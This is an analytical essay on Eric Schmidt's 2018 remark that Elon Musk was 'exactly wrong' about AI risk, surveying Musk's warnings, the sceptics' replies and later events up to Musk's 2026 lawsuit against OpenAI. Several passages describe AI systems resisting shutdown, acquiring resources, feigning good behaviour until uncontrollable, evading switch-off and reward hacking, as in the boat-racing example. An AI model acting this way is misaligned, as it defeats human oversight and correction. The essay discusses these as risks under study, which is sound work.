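# Eric Schmidt's 2018 remark that Elon Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI risk

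## What Schmidt said in Paris

On 25 May 2018 Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, told a technology conference in Paris that Elon Musk was "exactly wrong" about artificial intelligence. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had been warning since at least 2014 that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Schmidt said Musk did not understand the technology's benefits. He called AI fundamentally good for humanity and said society could police its misuse as it polices misuse of the telephone. Technology executives were already arguing publicly about how dangerous AI was, and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, had attacked Musk's warnings the summer before.

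### The setting

Schmidt was speaking at Viva Technology, or VivaTech, an annual fair for start-ups and large companies that the advertising group Publicis and the French newspaper publisher Les Echos launched in 2016. More than 100,000 people, including 1,900 journalists, attended over three days in 2018, according to the organisers' closing press release, Publicis Groupe's *Viva Technology* (2018). Google was one of the event's five "platinum partners".

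The interviewer, Maurice Lévy, had led Publicis for thirty years and was the driving force behind the fair. He already knew Schmidt. Ahmed recounts in *I had to turn down President Obama* (2026) that Lévy brought Schmidt, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and others to France in 2011 for a summit alongside the G8 meeting of world leaders, and that the group produced a report there on internet regulation.

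Press reports disagree about Schmidt's job at the time. MobileSyrup's *Eric Schmidt says AI is good for humanity, Elon Musk is wrong* (2018) captioned his photograph "Alphabet Chairman", Alphabet being Google's parent company. TechCrunch, which covered the interview the same day, said he left the chairmanship in December, and 9to5Google's *Talking Schmidt* said he left in February. Both dates mark steps in the handover. Alphabet (2017) announced on 21 December that Schmidt would step down as executive chairman at the January board meeting, which he did. On 1 February the company named John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, as the new chairman, as Vanian reported in *Alphabet Names John L. Hennessy As Executive Chairman* (2018).

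Alphabet's *Notice of 2018 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2018), which dates from four weeks before the Paris interview, is the most exact record of Schmidt's position at the time. It lists him as technical advisor to Alphabet, a member of its board and a visiting innovation fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He no longer chaired the company, but he was standing for re-election to the board on 6 June. He told the Paris audience that his work now centred on new applications of AI.

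### The answer, claim by claim

Lévy asked Schmidt about Musk's warnings. The press paraphrased the question and quoted the answer. 9to5Google published the longest transcription, placing the passage 2 hours and 15 minutes into the conference video. Schmidt began, "I think Elon is exactly wrong, so my position is clear." Lévy congratulated him on the catchphrase. Schmidt's reason was that Musk "doesn't understand the benefits that this technology will provide". He said AI and machine learning (software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules) were "so fundamentally good for humanity" and listed three benefits.

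The first was that AI makes every citizen smarter, "from the best educated to the least educated". He returned to this point after finishing the list, and called making people smarter "a net good". Elsewhere in his appearance, according to The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From Viva Technology 2018*, Schmidt acknowledged that AI in its present state could not do things better than humans, but could help them with insights and predictions. This suggests he meant that people make better decisions with AI's help, but still make the decisions themselves. He was presumably talking about work in general, since AI could already do some things better than humans. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's own DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the board game Go in the previous decade, as Metz (2018) recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

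Second, AI would let people live longer, "with less pain and less disease". The published accounts include no example from Schmidt, though Zuckerberg, at the same event, also spoke of AI that helps to identify and cure diseases. Third, AI would make economic and social systems "more fluid". The closest Schmidt came to explaining this phrase was saying, a little later, that he expected AI to make workers quicker and more productive.

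All three claims concern the size of the benefits. Someone could accept them and still think that AI might end in catastrophe, because a technology can be both very beneficial and very dangerous. To support his claim that Musk was "exactly wrong", Schmidt also had to address the dangers, which he did in his next sentences.

Schmidt described Musk as worried about "possible misuse" and said that he shared the worry, but he judged that "today the overwhelming benefit of this is positive". Gadgets 360 carried a wire story with CNET's version, in which Schmidt says he is "more convinced by the overwhelming benefit of AI". The difference is small, but CNET's version leaves out the word "today", which limits the judgement to the AI of 2018. The first wording, from 9to5Google, reads more like unedited speech and is probably closer to what he said.

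Schmidt then compared AI to the telephone. He asked whether anyone would refuse to invent it just because "evil people" might misuse it. His answer was that you would go ahead, and then "try to find a way to police the misuse of the telephone". The comparison rests on the assumption that harm comes from bad people misusing a useful device. It also implies that invention should come first and the search for safeguards should follow.

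### Jobs, public money and regulation

According to TechCrunch, Lévy joked that Schmidt had just given the journalists their headlines, then moved on to ask how AI and public policy could develop without leaving some groups behind. Schmidt answered that governments should fund research and education around the new technologies. He said the gains would reach everybody, including "the people who think they're in trouble", and cited data showing that workers earn more when their jobs become more complicated, "if they can be helped to do it".

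A McKinsey study of automation and skills, released at the same conference, forecast that by 2030 Western Europe's need for physical labour would fall by 16 per cent and its need for basic cognitive skills by 17 per cent, according to The Innovator. Jacques Bughin, one of the study's co-authors, thought the real issue was which new skills people would have to learn, rather than how many jobs would be lost. That supports Schmidt's call for public spending on education, but it also means that his promise to people "in trouble" depended on training programmes that somebody still had to set up and pay for.

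He was more confident about employment as a whole. "The embracement of AI is net positive for jobs," he said, and he predicted there would be "too many jobs". He reasoned that as a society ages, the share of people who work and pay taxes shrinks, and the services older people rely on run short of staff and money. The remaining workers therefore have to produce more, and he called AI "the best way to make them more productive".

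This is a reasonable answer to the fear that there will be too little work. It is less reassuring for workers whose own jobs disappear, because an ageing country can have too few nurses and too many clerks at the same time. The argument also assumes that AI will mostly help workers and seldom replace them. Schmidt stood by the claim for years, and Fortune (2023) quotes him predicting "not enough people for at least the next 30 years".

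Schmidt commented on regulation when Lévy asked how Google was adapting to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which took effect on the day of the interview. He said that the company had complied, a claim to which TechCrunch later attached a note that not everyone agreed. He added that governments had to weigh regulation against innovation, since rules "tend to benefit the current incumbents". He probably meant that a large firm can absorb the cost of lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. Google was itself an incumbent, so by his reasoning new rules would have helped it against smaller rivals, although established firms have other reasons to prefer fewer rules.

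Lévy also raised the idea that users should earn something from the businesses that companies like Google build on their personal data. Schmidt said he was "perfectly happy to redistribute the money" through taxes and regulation, but argued that consumers already benefit from free services. In the published accounts, he proposed no rule for AI and did not say who should do the policing he called for in his telephone comparison.

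### Misuse and loss of control

Three terms help clarify what Schmidt's answer covered. Narrow AI is AI built for particular tasks, such as playing Go or recognising images. AlphaGo, a narrow AI, could beat any human at Go but could do nothing else. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Nobody had built it in 2018, and Metz wrote that the idea still felt like science fiction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most disasters, even terrible ones, are not existential, because humanity survives them and recovers.

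AI could do harm through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, people deliberately do harm with an AI system that works as they intend, for example by faking a video of a politician. Loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm, is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

Metz describes an incident that illustrates the difference. OpenAI, a research laboratory Musk helped found, trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system piled up points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Nobody had misused it or wanted that behaviour, and the researchers had not lost control, because they could switch it off. The worry is that a far more capable system could pursue the wrong target and be hard to switch off.

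Musk's worry was mainly of this second kind. Metz summarizes it as the idea that if people create machines smarter than themselves, the machines "could turn against us". Three months before the Paris interview, Musk had complained on Twitter that the Harvard professor Steven Pinker was confusing narrow AI, such as the software in a car, with general AI, which would have vastly more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". Morris quotes the post in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (2018). A utility function measures how well a system is achieving its goal, and by "open-ended" Musk presumably meant that the goal has no natural stopping point. His description is about the machine and its goal, and doesn't involve an evil user.

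Schmidt, however, told the audience that Musk was concerned about "possible misuse". Musk had also said that AI could lead to a third world war, as International Business Times noted in its report on the interview, and a war between states that use AI as a weapon would count as misuse. But Schmidt treated this part of Musk's worry as the whole, and he did not mention loss of control in the answer the press reported.

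A charitable reading is that Schmidt was talking only about narrow AI, since he said "today" and thought that the AI of the day could only assist people. He may then have considered loss of control too remote to bring up in a short answer on stage. That would be a respectable position, but it needs an argument about how AI will develop, and his telephone example isn't one.

The comparison also misses Musk's view in another way. Schmidt asked whether anyone would have refused to invent the telephone, but International Business Times pointed out that Musk wanted governments to regulate AI before it got out of hand and had not called for developers to abandon it. Both men therefore accepted that people should build AI and restrain it. They disagreed about what the restraint was for and whether it could safely wait until after the invention.

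### The reception

Lévy's joke about headlines proved accurate. The Next Web's *It'd be great if AI experts stopped arguing like children* (2018), an opinion piece from the same day, likened Schmidt's words to a bucket of chum in shark-filled water and complained that stories of two feuding executives had appeared almost at once. Some reports simplified the dispute further. The wire story in Gadgets 360 described Musk as believing that AI "is bad for humanity", which is hard to reconcile with his car company's work on self-driving software.

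The Next Web made this last point against Schmidt himself, arguing that Musk obviously understood the benefits of AI because Tesla's business depended on them. This objection is strong because Schmidt's only reason for calling Musk wrong was that Musk didn't understand those benefits. The article's other objection is weaker. It called the telephone comparison "a bit dumb" to use against an inventor with one company that digs tunnels and another that connects brains to computers. Those companies show that Musk doesn't oppose invention, but they don't show whether AI resembles the telephone. The Next Web also criticized Musk, who had publicly dismissed Zuckerberg's understanding of AI as limited. It wanted all of them to stop discrediting one another and put the effort into educating the public and governments.

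9to5Google ended its report by siding with Musk. Its writer favoured "an overabundance of caution" and was uneasy that someone as powerful as Schmidt did not seem to take the threats seriously. The writer's reasons were that many people believed AI was already influencing elections, and that AI put great power in the hands of the few who owned the best tools, including Google. Both reasons concern what people do with AI, as Schmidt's argument did, rather than machines that escape human control.

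Neowin's *Eric Schmidt thinks Elon Musk is "exactly wrong" on artificial intelligence* argued that Schmidt and Zuckerberg would naturally want the public to hear good things about AI because Google and Facebook were investing heavily in it. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are bad, and Musk had money in AI as well. Neowin also introduced the telephone comparison as Schmidt's view "on the issue of Terminator AI", a reference to the films in which machines make war on humanity. Readers would have thought he had answered that fear, when he had talked only about policing people.

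## Musk's case for alarm

Schmidt's remarks in Paris did not answer the fear that Musk had been describing in public for almost four years. Musk made his case piecemeal, in answers to audience questions, Twitter posts and interviews, and his language was often more vivid than precise. His statements still contain an argument, and parts of it are stronger than the headlines suggested.

### The warnings, 2014 to 2018

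On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He gave his best-known warning on 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Asked by an audience member whether he planned to enter the field of AI, Musk guessed that it was "our biggest existential threat" and said he was coming round to the idea of national and international oversight. He said developers were "summoning the demon", like the man in the story who is sure he can control it with his pentagram and holy water. "Doesn't work out," he added, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he then had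 to ask the next questioner to repeat herself because he was still thinking about AI.

On 15 July 2017, Musk addressed a meeting of US state governors. When Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him about jobs, he began with safety instead. He called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, unlike car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which had harmed some people but never society as a whole. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* has the full passage.

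The speech drew criticism, most prominently from Zuckerberg, and Musk tried to calm the reaction on a Tesla earnings call in early August. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and added, "I do think there are great benefits to AI." *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed the remarks in full. They are hard to reconcile with Schmidt's claim, nearly ten months later, that Musk did not understand the benefits. Schmidt could still have thought that Musk underrated the benefits, but he didn't say so.

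After about a week of calm, Musk posted on 11 August that people should be concerned about AI safety because AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", which was then threatening a missile strike on Guam (Segarra 2017, *Elon Musk*). On 4 September, after Vladimir Putin had said that the country leading in AI would rule the world, Musk said national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI might start the war itself if it calculated that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win. Gajanan (2017) quotes these posts in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*.

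Musk made his fullest statement on 11 March 2018 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas, where he said that AI "scares the hell out of me". A month later, in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, he said that whoever developed "godlike digital super-intelligence" could take over the world, and he warned of "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape" (Ducharme, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*). Seizing power this way would be misuse, the danger Schmidt had in mind, but nobody could police an offender who already ruled the world.

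### The argument, step by step

Put together, Musk's case by the spring of 2018 ran as follows:

1. AI is improving faster than experts expect.
2. Narrow AI will cost jobs and make better weapons, but it does not threaten the human species.
3. Superintelligence does threaten the species.
4. Governments normally regulate an industry after it has done harm, and with superintelligence that would be too late.
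5. Governments should therefore create a public body that first gains insight into what developers are doing and afterwards oversees them.

Musk cited AlphaGo as evidence for the claim about speed. In Spaceship's *Elon Musk transcript* (2018), an edited record of the SXSW interview, he said AlphaGo went from losing to reasonably good Go players to beating the European champion in perhaps six to nine months. It then beat Lee Sedol and the reigning world champion. A successor that learned only by playing against itself beat AlphaGo 100 games to nil. Preliasco (2018) wrote in *Our Last Innovation?* that the successor trained for 70 hours.

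AlphaGo shows that a capability can arrive very suddenly. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a narrow AI's progress at it is weak evidence of how soon a general AI will arrive. Musk asserted that the two were linked. In the same interview he forecast that by the end of 2019 self-driving software would handle "essentially all modes of driving" and be at least twice as safe as a person, which no carmaker achieved. He also said experts disagreed with him because they define themselves by their intelligence and dislike the idea that a machine could be smarter. That is a guess about their motives, and even if it were true of every sceptic, it wouldn't make any of them wrong.

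Musk asserted that narrow AI is "not a species-level risk", in remarks quoted by Syrmopoulos in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*. This is compatible with his posts about a third world war. A military program could launch a first strike without being superintelligent, but Musk seems to have thought that humanity would survive such a war, and a war that people recover from is not an existential catastrophe. At SXSW he talked about a new dark age and a settlement on Mars that could help to restart civilisation afterwards, though he gave no reason to be confident of the recovery.

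Musk's whole case depends on superintelligence being dangerous, the claim he argued for least. In the demon story, he assumed that control would fail without explaining why. He later made a better argument in an interview excerpted in Axios' *Elon Musk*, saying that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain, and that they live in zoos or in patches of jungle that amount to large cages. The analogy shows how a less intelligent species can lose control of its future even if nobody hates it. Its weakness is that evolution shaped humans to compete for land and food, whereas engineers would build an AI and try to choose its goals.

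Bostrom's book gives the reasoning that Musk left out. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system that has been switched off cannot reach its goal. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off, whatever its designers had asked it to do. Musk was probably alluding to this argument when he wrote of an "open-ended utility function" in his post about Steven Pinker.

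Musk argued for early regulation. He told the governors that a government usually sets up an agency only after bad things happen, the public protests, and companies resist for many years. Societies could tolerate this with cars and aircraft because each accident killed a limited number of people and the survivors learned from it. If a technology's first serious failure could leave no survivors, regulators cannot count on learning from it. This reasoning holds only if superintelligence is that dangerous, but given that premise it is hard to fault, and it is a direct answer to Schmidt's plan of inventing first and policing afterwards.

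Musk's second reason for alarm was competition between companies, and it doesn't depend on AI causing extinction or on anyone having bad intentions. He said a competitor that builds AI will crush a company that doesn't, so no company can safely slow down alone, and shareholders will complain if it tries. He argued that only a regulator can slow "all the teams in the game" at once.

Musk cited precedents for a public body to oversee AI, arguing that few Americans would abolish the aviation regulator and trust manufacturers not to cut corners in a bad quarter. On the earnings call he distinguished insight from oversight, saying that officials should learn what is going on before they decide on any rules. He had asked for more when he spoke to the governors, telling them that regulators should make companies pause until they were convinced it was safe to go on. He did not say how a regulator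 would recognise a safe system, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported after SXSW that he didn't know who should do the regulating. His comparison with nuclear warheads, which nobody would let just anyone build, doesn't help much here, because governments know what a warhead does, while in 2018 nobody had built a superintelligence to inspect.

### Hawking, Russell and other worried scientists

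The physicist Stephen Hawking was also alarmed, telling the BBC in 2014 that true AI "could spell the end of the human race". His reason, as quoted by International Business Times, was that such an AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution would leave humans unable to compete. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. This mechanism, which Musk's demon metaphor lacked, would explain why people might have little time to react. It assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which isn't certain.

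Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, reasoned more cautiously. He thought human-level AI was a real possibility this century and that a good outcome would probably require answering very hard questions, so researchers should start on them early. Max Tegmark recounts the conversation in *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks. Russell's argument holds even if disaster is distant or improbable, and it supports funding research, whereas Musk's supports regulation.

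In January 2015, Musk attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico and pledged money for AI safety research. More than 8,000 people eventually signed an open letter from the conference urging researchers to make AI beneficial as well as more capable.

Other researchers were worried about misuse of AI instead. After Musk's speech to the governors, David Ha of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, said his concern was that people would use machine learning to mask unethical conduct. François Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras, thought the greatest threat was mass control of the population through armies of propaganda bots. Both replies appear in ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI* (2017), and both are closer to Schmidt's idea of the problem than to Musk's.

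### OpenAI and the quarrel with Larry Page

In February 2018, Pinker objected that Musk builds what he warns against, saying that if Musk were serious he would stop making self-driving cars. Musk replied with his post about narrow and general AI, which answers the objection as far as cars are concerned. As Morris pointed out, even a perfect self-driving car would have nothing resembling a mind that could decide to harm people.

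Musk backed AI development even as he warned about its risks. By 2014 he had invested in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain able to think like a person, and he said he wanted to "keep an eye on" the technology. In late 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, which set out to build general AI. He said he did this because Google was too far ahead and its leaders weren't worried enough.

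Musk tells a story about Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Tegmark watched the two argue late into the night at a party Musk gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Page believed that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He feared that paranoia about AI would delay this future or lead the military to take over the technology. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page at times called him "specieist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

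Musk later told a court that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. It can't be the whole reason, because Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written to Musk on 25 May 2015 that if AI was "going to happen anyway", someone other than Google should build it first. But Musk was truly alarmed about Google. In February 2016 he wrote to another co-founder, Greg Brockman, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to emails published by The Decoder, a technology news site.

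OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Musk gave it at least $38 million. By 2017 its founders had concluded that donations would not pay for advanced AI, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and majority owner. He lost the power struggle and left in 2018, shortly before Schmidt's remark.

### xAI and the 2026 trial

In 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

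By then he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. On 28 April 2026 he told a jury in Oakland, California, that AI "could kill us all", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He argued that the only way to prevent this was to keep AI away from people trying to make money from it, but then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

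Savitt had evidence for his suggestion. OpenAI has published a November 2015 email in which Musk said an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would "probably" be better than a pure nonprofit. Musk has also changed his mind about who should check AI models. In 2018 he wanted a public body to do it, but in July 2026 he proposed that rival laboratories inspect each other's models before release, with government acting only if a company ignored a problem. He said in the interview covered in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that officials without deep technical understanding would struggle to judge a model.

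He has been more consistent about the danger itself. He was warning about it in 2014, before he had an AI company to promote. In the same July interview, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, although he now thought abundance was the most likely result. He conceded that founding OpenAI had sped up AI, which he hadn't intended, and said that one could be sad about this or "join the club".

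Musk has been inconsistent about profit and about regulators, but that doesn't affect whether superintelligence would be dangerous or whether regulation after a final disaster would be useless. His record does matter for claims he asked people to take on trust. He told both the governors and the SXSW audience that he had seen the most advanced AI, and at SXSW he said it could do far more than almost anyone knew. His listeners couldn't check that, and his missed forecast for self-driving cars is a reason to discount it. His later conduct gives some support to his argument about competition. He had told the governors that companies would build AI because they couldn't risk letting a competitor do it alone, and six years later he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped found as a rival to Google.

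## The case against alarm: Schmidt, Zuckerberg and other technology leaders

Schmidt had been arguing against alarm for at least two years when he called Musk "exactly wrong" in Paris, and several other technology leaders were doing the same. They argued mainly that superintelligence was too far off to worry about yet, that the danger wasn't real, and that alarm did harm by holding back useful technology. Some of them used more than one of these arguments, which sometimes conflicted.

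### Schmidt before Paris

In March 2016, two weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs* (Roberts, 2016) summed up Schmidt's view of films in which machines enslave humanity as "pure applesauce". Schmidt gave a fuller answer that June, when an interviewer at a conference in Stockholm asked him about Musk's and Hawking's predictions. He replied that both were brilliant men but neither was a computer scientist, according to Business Insider India's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears*. That objection would not apply to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who shares their concern and co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

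Schmidt then imagined a loss of control in which computers became clever enough to want to destroy humanity "due to some bug". He asked whether people wouldn't notice and start switching the computers off. The AI would have to keep moving to computers that people had not yet switched off, until it reached the last one. "It's a movie," he said, and added that the state of the earth "currently does not support any of these scenarios".

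This answer was a good one for the AI of 2016, which had no means of escaping, but for superintelligence it assumes that people would notice the problem in time. A system with a reason to avoid being switched off would also have a reason to behave well until nobody could switch it off. Google's own researchers at DeepMind thought the off switch needed work, and had just described a "big red button" for AI in an academic paper. A system that learns from rewards can learn to prevent interruptions if they reduce its reward.

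The same month, Schmidt and Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, argued in *Let’s Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that people often fear a new technology before it improves their lives. Critics once thought the Kodak camera would destroy art, and many people thought electricity was too dangerous to use. Experts had also doubted that self-driving cars could ever be safe enough for public roads. But when one car makes a mistake, all the others can learn from it, whereas human drivers rarely learn from each other's.

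They called doomsday scenarios worth "thoughtful consideration", but said AI still did well only at narrow, repetitive tasks. They added that Google and other companies were already studying how to make sure people could interrupt AI systems and how to protect those systems from cyberattacks. They advised getting to work instead of panicking.

The article is more careful than Schmidt's answer in Paris because it treats human control as a problem researchers have to solve. Its historical argument is weaker because it relies on the camera and electricity, two technologies that turned out well. Even the early fear of electricity was partly correct, since electricity killed people before engineers and governments made it safer. Musk's point about regulation was that people can learn from mistakes only if somebody survives them.

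At a security conference in San Francisco in February 2017, Schmidt said he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI, as Hackett (2017) reported in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt*. He had doubted that machine learning would scale up or generalise beyond specialised tasks. He changed his mind after a 2012 Google experiment in which a network running on thousands of processors learned to recognise cats in YouTube images. He still thought general AI was decades away, though having underestimated AI once gave him some reason to be less sure of that. He called questions about an AI apocalypse important but "ones that we're not facing right now", and staked his reputation on fewer traffic accidents and better medical diagnoses being "the real narrative" of the next five years.

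A year later, his estimate was shorter. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2018, he said that "movie-inspired death scenarios" were "one to two decades away". "Let's worry about them in a while," he said. Asked again whether people could control technology that surpassed human intelligence, he answered, "Humans will remain in charge of [AI] for the rest of time." Defense News printed both statements.

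Taken literally, the statements contradict each other, because machines can't be one or two decades from taking over if humans will always stay in charge. Schmidt may have meant that the necessary technology was that far away and that people would use the time to make sure they kept control. That would fit his article with Thrun. But his confidence would then depend on unfinished research, and his advice to worry later would make that research less likely to get done.

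He also told the Munich audience that AI made too many errors for life-critical decisions and that he "wouldn't put it in charge of command and control". This was sensible advice, but an argument based on errors gives people less reason to keep control as the errors become rarer. In the same appearance he complained that the United States and Europe had no equivalent of China's national AI programme. Competition between national programmes could push governments to give AI more authority before it was ready.

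### Zuckerberg and Musk

Zuckerberg first tried to change Musk's mind in private. On 19 November 2014, less than a month after the "summoning the demon" speech, he invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, California, with two researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives. They argued that he was wrong. Yann LeCun, the head of the laboratory, told Metz that Musk said to them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

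The disagreement became public on 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk's speech to the governors. Clifford recounts in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg* that Zuckerberg read out a viewer's question during a live Facebook broadcast. The viewer had seen an interview in which Musk described AI as his largest fear for the future, and wanted to know what Zuckerberg thought.

Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic". He didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and he called their negativity "pretty irresponsible". Axios (2017) reported that he expected AI to improve the quality of life in many ways within five to ten years. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) quotes him most fully, including his concession that people can use technology for good or bad and need to be careful about what they build. But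 he found it "really questionable" to slow AI down. He said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis for the sick.

Musk replied on Twitter two days later, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." When another user asked him to win over sceptics with strong arguments in a blog post, he wrote only that a film about AI was coming soon, as Samuelson (2017) noted in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*. Musk presumably meant *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which came out the following spring.

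That evening Zuckerberg published a post about AI's promise for health care and self-driving cars. He didn't mention Musk, but he noted that a Facebook AI paper had just won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, read this as a reply to Musk's word "limited". The award was evidence that Facebook's researchers understood AI, but it was irrelevant to superintelligence because image-recognition software is narrow AI.

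Neither man had answered the other. Zuckerberg defended cars and medical tools that Musk had not attacked, and Musk insulted Zuckerberg instead of explaining what he had misunderstood. Musk had, however, told the governors that regulators should make companies pause. Narrow and general AI use many of the same methods and machines, so a pause meant for one could delay the other. That would have been a strong objection to Musk's plan, but Zuckerberg didn't make it in the broadcast.

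On 24 May 2018, the day before Schmidt's interview, Zuckerberg faced the same question at VivaTech. He again pointed to AI's benefits, and said he agreed with Musk's recent criticism of journalists for reporting crashes of self-driving cars while ignoring the deaths such cars could prevent. Zuckerberg extended that reasoning to AI in general, saying that people who want to slow progress "need to own some of the responsibility" for every day without cures or safer cars. *Mark Zuckerberg responds to Elon Musk's warnings against AI* (Business Insider India, 2018), the source of the quotation, also reports that he took AI ethics seriously and expected problems along the way.

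Zuckerberg had been less reassuring in April, when he testified to Congress about Facebook's failures over privacy and misinformation. He said that many of the company's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand". The systems were narrow and Facebook could switch them off, but a company that doesn't understand how its systems make decisions will find it harder to predict what more capable ones will do.

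### The other sceptics and their reasons

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought the danger was real but distant. In September 2017 he said that the control problem Musk worried about was not "imminent" and that people shouldn't panic, but that they shouldn't "blithely ignore" the possibility that it would emerge eventually (VentureBeat, 2017). His disagreement with Musk was narrower than the headlines implied. In a question-and-answer session covered in the World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016), he had shared Musk's and Hawking's concern about a few people controlling "a platform with extreme intelligence", though he had seen no concrete proposal for regulating it.

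Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew a stronger conclusion from the same premise. At a private conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, he said that AI systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend so much time worrying about superintelligence. He called the worry "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists and said Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers. Many researchers were indeed unconcerned, but Russell was an obvious exception. Another was Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who told Metz that researchers were building very powerful systems and "cannot understand their impact".

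Experts had also misjudged how soon AI would advance, which was a reason to distrust confident timetables. Leading researchers had expected a computer to need another decade to master Go, and two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, LeCun said that such a machine was unlikely to exist.

A distant danger may also need early preparation. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, agreed with the sceptics that the threat had not arrived, and he considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He wanted researchers to use the "downtime" to prepare for serious problems "in the decades to come". The argument from distance shows that people have time, but its main weakness is that nobody knew whether that was more time than they needed to make AI safe.

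Other sceptics denied there was a danger to prepare for. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, debated the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris at the Palm Springs conference. Harris argued that competition between developers might leave too little time to build superintelligence safely. "This is something you have made up," Brooks answered, and he implied that the argument was unscientific because nobody could prove it right or wrong. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, said that he and others had tried without success to teach Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers".

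Brooks had a fair point, since no experiment in 2018 could show what a superintelligence would do. But Schmidt's prediction that humans will remain in charge for the rest of time couldn't be tested either. Researchers could at least test parts of the argument on small systems, as OpenAI's boat-racing program had already shown.

Jeff Bezos said in April 2018 that a "general AI overlord that subjugates us or kills us all" was not something to worry about, as quoted in Beebom's *Bezos Contradicts Gates, Musk*. CIO Dive reported that he was worried about autonomous weapons. Like Schmidt, he took seriously what people might do with AI but rejected the idea that it might escape human control.

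Zuckerberg argued mainly that alarm does harm because delaying AI can cost lives, which can be true even if AI poses some danger. The argument looks weaker when those deaths are compared with the risk of human extinction. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017. If delaying AI by a year would cost a million lives, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 7,500. Zuckerberg could have replied that nobody can measure so small a probability, and that a delay might not reduce the risk at all. Those are good objections to a particular proposal for slowing AI, but they don't make it irresponsible to warn about the risk.

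### The objection from commercial interest

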